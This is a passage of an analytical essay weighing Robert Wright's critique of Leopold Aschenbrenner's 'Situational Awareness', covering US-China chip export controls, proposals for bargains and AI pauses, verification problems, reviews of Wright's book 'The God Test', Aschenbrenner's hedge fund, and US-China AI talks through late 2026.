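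Labenz added that China would also lose the ordinary chips it gets from Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's ordinary chips as well as the most advanced ones, and a single car can contain thousands of chips. Wright replied that many of these are low-performance chips, which other countries also make. His reply is only partly convincing, since Labenz understood that much of the volume still came from Taiwan. It will become stronger if the controls succeed in pushing China to make more of its own chips.

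Defenders of the controls can also say that slowing China's AI is worth some added risk over Taiwan. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that American cyber security depends on the largest possible lead over China. But the better the controls work, the further China falls behind, and the more it could gain by stopping America's supply (see the last column of the table). Controls that barely slow China would avoid this problem, but they would bring little benefit and still remove China's stake in the factories.

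The controls have always had gaps. In 2024, Labenz described a black market in chips and said that Chinese companies could rent computing power from American suppliers in places such as Singapore. The controls were still in force in April 2026, when Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, described Taiwan's advanced chips as going to the West and not to China. He reported that McGuire wanted to tighten the already tough restrictions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had disagreed over China policy all year, and that Huang was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

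### From a bargain over Taiwan to a national pause

In November 2024, Wright offered Labenz an alternative that he admitted was vague. He would begin with the US-China relationship and leave AI until later. China's leader would promise not to invade Taiwan or stage threatening military displays for the rest of the American president's term. In return, the president would stop sending Taiwan weapons and try to prevent provocative visits like Nancy Pelosi's as speaker of the House. The two governments would also agree on rules for disputed islands in the region.

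Under Wright's proposal, the United States would first stop lecturing China about human rights and drop the sanctions tied to them. Wright calls China's treatment of the Uyghurs "horrible", but he thinks America has no leverage over it and that the sanctions put innocent Uyghurs out of work. The governments would turn to AI only after that, with inspectors visiting data centres and a regular exchange of credible data. Wright said that if China refused, America would at least have tried.

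The Taiwan part has a practical advantage, because arms shipments and military exercises are easy to see. Halting the shipments would also weaken the argument in Beijing that an invasion will only get harder. But the two promises are unequal, because when the president's term ended, China would still have its forces, while Taiwan would have gone years without new American weapons. Taiwan would have no say in the bargain, and its government might reasonably regard it as a way of gaining time by putting the island at greater risk.

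By 2026 Wright was emphasizing what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge governments gain of each other by being fully engaged and on good terms. He told Rozenshtein that tense rivals can still make some useful deals, but that formal monitoring will probably not be enough for AI without this knowledge. This makes the plan more realistic about inspections but slower to carry out, because good relations take years to build. The delay matters because Wright expects serious disruption soon.

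In his April 2026 newsletter, Wright argued that restraint can be a form of defence. His example was Richard Nixon, who signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, choosing to leave American missiles vulnerable. As long as the Soviet Union verifiably did the same, neither side had to fear that the other could strike first and then block the retaliation.

Wright was answering Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, who had said that dialogue would not stop states from hacking one another. Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws, had prompted the exchange. Schneider said this was unlike a pandemic, which threatens everyone. Wright disagreed, because one government could mistake an ordinary computer failure for the start of a cyberattack and retaliate, with catastrophic results for both sides. He therefore considered the game non-zero-sum,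 even though each side would still like to read the other's secrets.

Wright is right that both sides could lose, but the treaty is an imperfect model. Software is much harder for a rival to observe than the large installations that missile defences need. Wright himself acknowledged that a cyberattack, unlike a missile, often doesn't reveal where it came from.

In the NonZero Newsletter on 20 November 2026, Wright called for a national AI pause and dismissed the arguments against it. This was a considerable change from the bargain he proposed in 2024, which depended on China's consent, because the United States could begin a national pause on its own.

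### The case against trusting China

Wright has invited some capable critics onto his podcast, including Jeremie Harris, who founded Gladstone AI with his brother Edouard. Wright's newsletter released his debate with Jeremie about China to the public on 5 November 2026. In *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, an interview on the podcast The Trajectory, the brothers argue that trusting China on AGI is dangerous, point to continuing espionage in Western labs, and say that slowing China's progress may be vital to making AI safe. They also discuss tamper-proof chips as a way to check compliance with an agreement.

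Such chips would make verification easier, but only in data centres that use them. Export controls drive China toward making its own chips, and Americans would have to trust China to make those tamper-proof. A government that wants to verify an agreement through hardware therefore has a reason to keep selling China chips, which conflicts with the aim of slowing China down.

Even perfect monitoring of chips would miss progress in algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and researchers can work on them without a giant data centre. An inspector could confirm that China had stopped its largest training runs while its researchers kept improving algorithms for when the runs resumed. The same would be true in the United States, which is one reason Wright wants more than formal inspections. But the "organic transparency" he proposes depends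 on good relations, and his critics doubt that China would act honestly even if relations were good.

Espionage is the Harris brothers' most concrete evidence about China's intentions. It shows that China will break rules to catch up, which should worry anyone relying on its promises. It doesn't show what China would do with a lead, because a country that feared American domination would also have reason to steal. Espionage also complicates the case against a pause. If China depends partly on stolen American research, an American pause would leave it less new work to steal, though it would also give China time to make full use of what it already had.

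In *The US-China AI Race*, recorded on 8 June, Wright (2026) raised the possibility of a global pause with another guest, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute and Georgetown University. The conversation also covers the case against global AI governance. A pause by one country is harder to justify than a global one, because a rival can ignore it. In April, Wright cited an estimate that America was seven months ahead. If China kept working at full speed, an American pause of seven months could erase that lead, and a longer one could put China in front.

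A conditional pause would limit that risk. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends the idea for AI companies. One company would stop training more capable models, move staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. The United States could do something similar for two or three months while it pressed China to accept inspections, and would keep more than half of a seven-month lead if China refused. But Irving warns that a promise to pause if others do would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they rarely do. American officials would face the same difficulty, since they would have only a few months to judge whether China had really stopped.

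## How was Wright's critique received, and what has happened since?

Aschenbrenner has made no known public reply to Wright. Wright gave him little reason to reply, because *Situational Awareness* was only one of many subjects in a long conversation about China and the risk of an AI arms race, and Wright put the second half of the conversation behind a paywall. However, Labenz released the whole recording for free.

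The closest thing to a reply from Aschenbrenner predates Wright's critique. In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the essay might itself alert China to the importance of AGI. Aschenbrenner agreed that this was a hard trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. So, like Wright, he accepts that what Americans say can change what China does. But he worried that China would learn how much AGI matters, whereas Wright worries that China will feel threatened.

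Labenz gave the fullest response to Wright's critique and agreed with most of its diagnosis. In his introduction to their 2024 conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, he called the plan to corner China "extremely risky" and feared that it would leave all of humanity worse off. He thought AI was much more likely to bring a terrible outcome for everyone than to leave his grandchildren speaking Chinese. He also mentioned Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, who wants the West to show China that Western AI development is benign. Labenz questioned this advice because he wasn't sure the development was benign.

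He liked Wright's idea of repairing relations first, but he had found no satisfactory plan of his own and thought the problem of secret cheating was "really tough". He believed that cutting economic ties with China would make war more likely, but he agreed with the hawks that America should become able to make advanced chips at home.

His own suggestions were small, such as more contact between Chinese and American AI researchers, sister-city programmes, and leaving TikTok alone. He admitted that close friendships among European scientists had not prevented the First World War. Wright invited him partly because their views already overlapped, so his support is weaker evidence than support from someone Wright had persuaded.

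### Reviews of "The God Test"

Wright's book had a mixed reception. Scialabba (2026), writing in UnHerd, called Wright's newsletter "a lone, sane voice for international cooperation" on AI. Kirkus Reviews (2026) described the book as a case for bringing AI closer to human values "by changing ourselves". Publishers Weekly's review, *The God Test*, found the book "intriguing but unconvincing". A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also called *The God Test* (2026), read Wright as trying to warn of AI's dangers better than the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has, but said he "falls somewhat short".

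Critics on the left distrusted the premise. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) praised the book's faith in humanity but called for "skepticism and resistance, not AI accommodation". Jacob Bacharach's review in The New Republic, *Adopt AI or Die?*, opens with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because so much depends on it. Diderot replied that an imam could make the same argument.

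That reply works against any argument that rests mainly on enormous stakes. Wright and Aschenbrenner both think AI is extremely dangerous, but Wright concludes that America must cooperate with China and Aschenbrenner that America must beat it. Choosing between them depends on whether racing or negotiating would reduce the danger, not on how large the danger is.

The most detailed criticism of Wright's policy came from someone who had read him for about fifteen years and reviewed *The God Test* on the blog Finite Ape. The reviewer complained that Wright's proposals amount to little more than "slow down and cooperate", and that he never asks whether they are feasible. The book describes how Kennedy and Khrushchev used cognitive empathy to end the Cuban missile crisis. The reviewer objected that two rivals can both give up nuclear weapons and be no worse off, because the weapons bring little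 benefit in peacetime. But AI earns money every day for the companies and states that have it, so each has a reason to keep improving it whatever the others do.

This is a good objection, and it also applies to Aschenbrenner's eventual deal with China. An agreement could soften the problem by letting companies keep selling their existing models while barring them from training stronger ones, but they would still lose the profits from the next generation. Governments have restricted profitable products before, such as the ozone-destroying chemicals they phased out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. But manufacturers could sell substitutes for those chemicals, and a superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

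The reviewer also says that Wright mistakes engineering for evolution, for instance by comparing the training of a language model to mutation, and that this makes AI seem more mysterious and frightening than it is. If the reviewer is right, the mistake weakens the book's cosmic claims more than its case against a race, which depends on social upheaval, mistrust between governments and the risk of war.

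### Other critics of the essay

Other writers criticized *Situational Awareness* on different grounds. Trent Kannegieter disputed its timelines in Lawfare, and critics on the Effective Altruism Forum considered its national-security framing dangerous in itself.

Another early critic feared a self-fulfilling prophecy. The critic argued that China often adopts Western ideas, from communism to the population fears behind the one-child policy, so Beijing will treat AI as a weapon if Washington does. The critic also doubted that China seizes every technological advantage it can, citing genetics. After a Chinese scientist made the first gene-edited babies, China sent him to prison for three years.

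Wright also warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he thinks China will react to America's threats, whereas the early critic thinks it might copy America's ideas. America can guard against copying by quietly securing its labs and avoiding talk of a race. Silence would not be enough to keep China from reacting out of fear, because it will notice the export controls whatever Americans say about them. Washington would have to change its policy or reassure Beijing in some other way.

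Wright's version also concedes an unusual amount to Aschenbrenner. Both men think AI will transform the world soon, so better evidence for rapid progress does not refute Wright. He objects to the plan on diplomatic grounds, above all because of how it looks from Beijing. His remedy is unusual too. Rozenshtein said on the Lawfare podcast that "The God Test" is a book about AI and geopolitics that ends with a case for mindfulness meditation. Wright wants people to overcome the habits of mind that make enemies seem worse than they are. That may be good advice, but it is a slow way to change government policy if superintelligence is two years off.

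### Influence in Washington

Wright told Labenz that Ivanka Trump had shared the essay on Twitter, which helped bring it into political conversation. By October 2025, Goldman was describing Aschenbrenner's influence from Silicon Valley to Washington as "outsize" (*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, 2025).

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US race for AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The recommendation closely resembles The Project, which Aschenbrenner had proposed five months earlier. The timing doesn't prove that he inspired it, because Washington was already competing with China over AI and had begun controlling chip exports in 2022.

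Company leaders were also increasingly describing AI development as a race. Labenz remembered Sam Altman saying that Americans shouldn't base decisions about AI on what they thought China might do. By 2024 Altman had published an article presenting a choice between AI with Western values and AI with autocratic ones. Labenz also noted that Trump had said America must win an AI arms race with China.

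Labenz passed on an explanation for hawkishness toward China that doesn't involve Aschenbrenner. Republicans and Democrats had been blocking each other's bills, so people who wanted something done in Washington presented it as a way to get ahead of China. He cautioned that this was secondhand and that he had no experience of Washington himself. Still, it fits the fact that hawkishness had spread well beyond people who expect superintelligence. Aschenbrenner most likely contributed by giving China hawks a deadline and AI researchers a reason to listen to them.

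### Who gains from talk of a race?

Wright has a less flattering explanation for the change in Altman. "Sam Altman can get subsidies by scaring us," he told Labenz, adding that Altman also wanted permission, and ideally money, to build nuclear reactors. Politicians gain too, because frightened voters pay attention to them. The argument Wright calls "But China!" also gives companies a reason to ask for lighter rules. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) makes a similar case, calling the story of an existential contest "a convenient shield" for the industry.

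Such motives are a reason to check what executives say about China, but they don't refute it. If China's leaders would abuse a decisive advantage, they would do so whether or not Altman received a subsidy. The motives are more useful for explaining why the race argument spread so fast. Altman's change of position is weak evidence that China had become more dangerous, because he stood to gain from the change either way.

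Aschenbrenner has a financial interest of his own. After leaving OpenAI, he set up a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest based on his forecasts. It held $1.5 billion when Goldman wrote about it in October 2025. In the Fortune article *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the fund grew to $45 billion by betting largely borrowed money on memory chips and data centres. An all-out national effort to build AI would probably raise demand for both.

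The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. As AI stocks fell, its lenders demanded more collateral, and selling shares to raise it pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were betting against it. Aschenbrenner sold most of his publicly traded holdings to Citadel, a larger fund, at more than 10 percent below their market value. According to Roytburg, Aschenbrenner's fund survived with $10 billion. It was down 67 percent for the month but up 80 percent for the year, and it kept its stake in Anthropic. Roytburg adds that Aschenbrenner was about to marry Amodei's chief of staff.

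These losses are weak evidence about whether Aschenbrenner is right about AI. He had borrowed too much to survive a sudden fall in prices, and such a fall can happen even if superintelligence is two years away. The Anthropic stake matters more to the argument, because he profits from the success of one of the companies whose future he is advising the government about.

### Forecasts and Chinese models

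In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). His essay implied roughly the same date, so his forecast has barely moved in two and a half years, while the AI Futures Project has moved sharply toward it. The pace of AI progress so far has supported Aschenbrenner more than the critics who thought his dates absurd, although his deadlines have not yet arrived.

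The Project has not begun either. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so he still has time, but as of December 2026 private companies and their shareholders own the leading American labs. The government has intervened in other ways. It put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two advanced Anthropic models, and lifted them after the company added safeguards. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that Washington would come to treat the strongest models as a security matter. It also shows that the government can exert considerable control without taking over a lab.

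Wright was also right that China could compete. In July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Three months earlier, Wright had cited an estimate of a seven-month American lead.

The policy implications are less clear. Aschenbrenner can say that he urged America to secure its labs and that it is now worse off because it failed to. Wright can say that years of export controls have left America with a lead of only months and a more hostile rival. Nobody knows how large the lead would be without the controls, so its small size doesn't show that they failed. But it does mean that America is in the kind of close race that Aschenbrenner himself considers most dangerous.

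By September, some American strategists were trying to avoid choosing between the two men's policies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper by RAND, a research organization that often advises the government. Because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. The paper's aim of "geopolitical advantage" is close to Aschenbrenner's, but its list of things to build includes ways to see who has computing power, at home and abroad, and technology for verifying agreements. Wright's approach would need both.

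### Talks with China and calls to slow down

Diplomacy has gone further than Aschenbrenner's essay would suggest. Axios reported in September 2026 that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little.

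These talks support Wright on a limited point, since they show that two governments in a race can still discuss its dangers. They don't refute Aschenbrenner, who called it "fanciful" to expect an agreement to go slowly together, because nothing announced so far limits the training of more powerful models. The military pledge also had a precedent in 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Labenz welcomed that agreement as the least one could hope for.

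An article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, may matter more than the summit. Published days before the leaders met, it warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with what people expect of it, and that humanity might not survive this. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers it the strongest statement about existential risk to appear in a source this authoritative. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

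If China's leaders share the journal's fear, Wright's hope that both countries will recognize a common threat looks less naive than it did in 2024. But anyone who fears an intelligence explosion also thinks one is possible, which brings back the temptation to strike first. The early critic advised against drawing China's attention to the subject, but it is too late for that now.

Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may push toward an intelligence explosion without expecting one. That would be bad for both men's plans, because Aschenbrenner's depends on a comfortable American lead and Wright's depends on China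 seeing the danger.

The American labs have also changed their tone. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Axios reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. This counts against Wright's lobbying explanation, because executives who invoke China to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for a slowdown. A cynic could answer that large companies like rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But if self-interest can explain both resisting regulation and asking for a slowdown, it doesn't explain much about either.

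The executives have moved toward Wright's position that more time is needed. But Amodei still opposes a general pause, and Aschenbrenner always wanted America to have a large enough lead to slow down late in the race. If the American lead is still about seven months, the six-month delay Aschenbrenner had in mind would use up nearly all of it.
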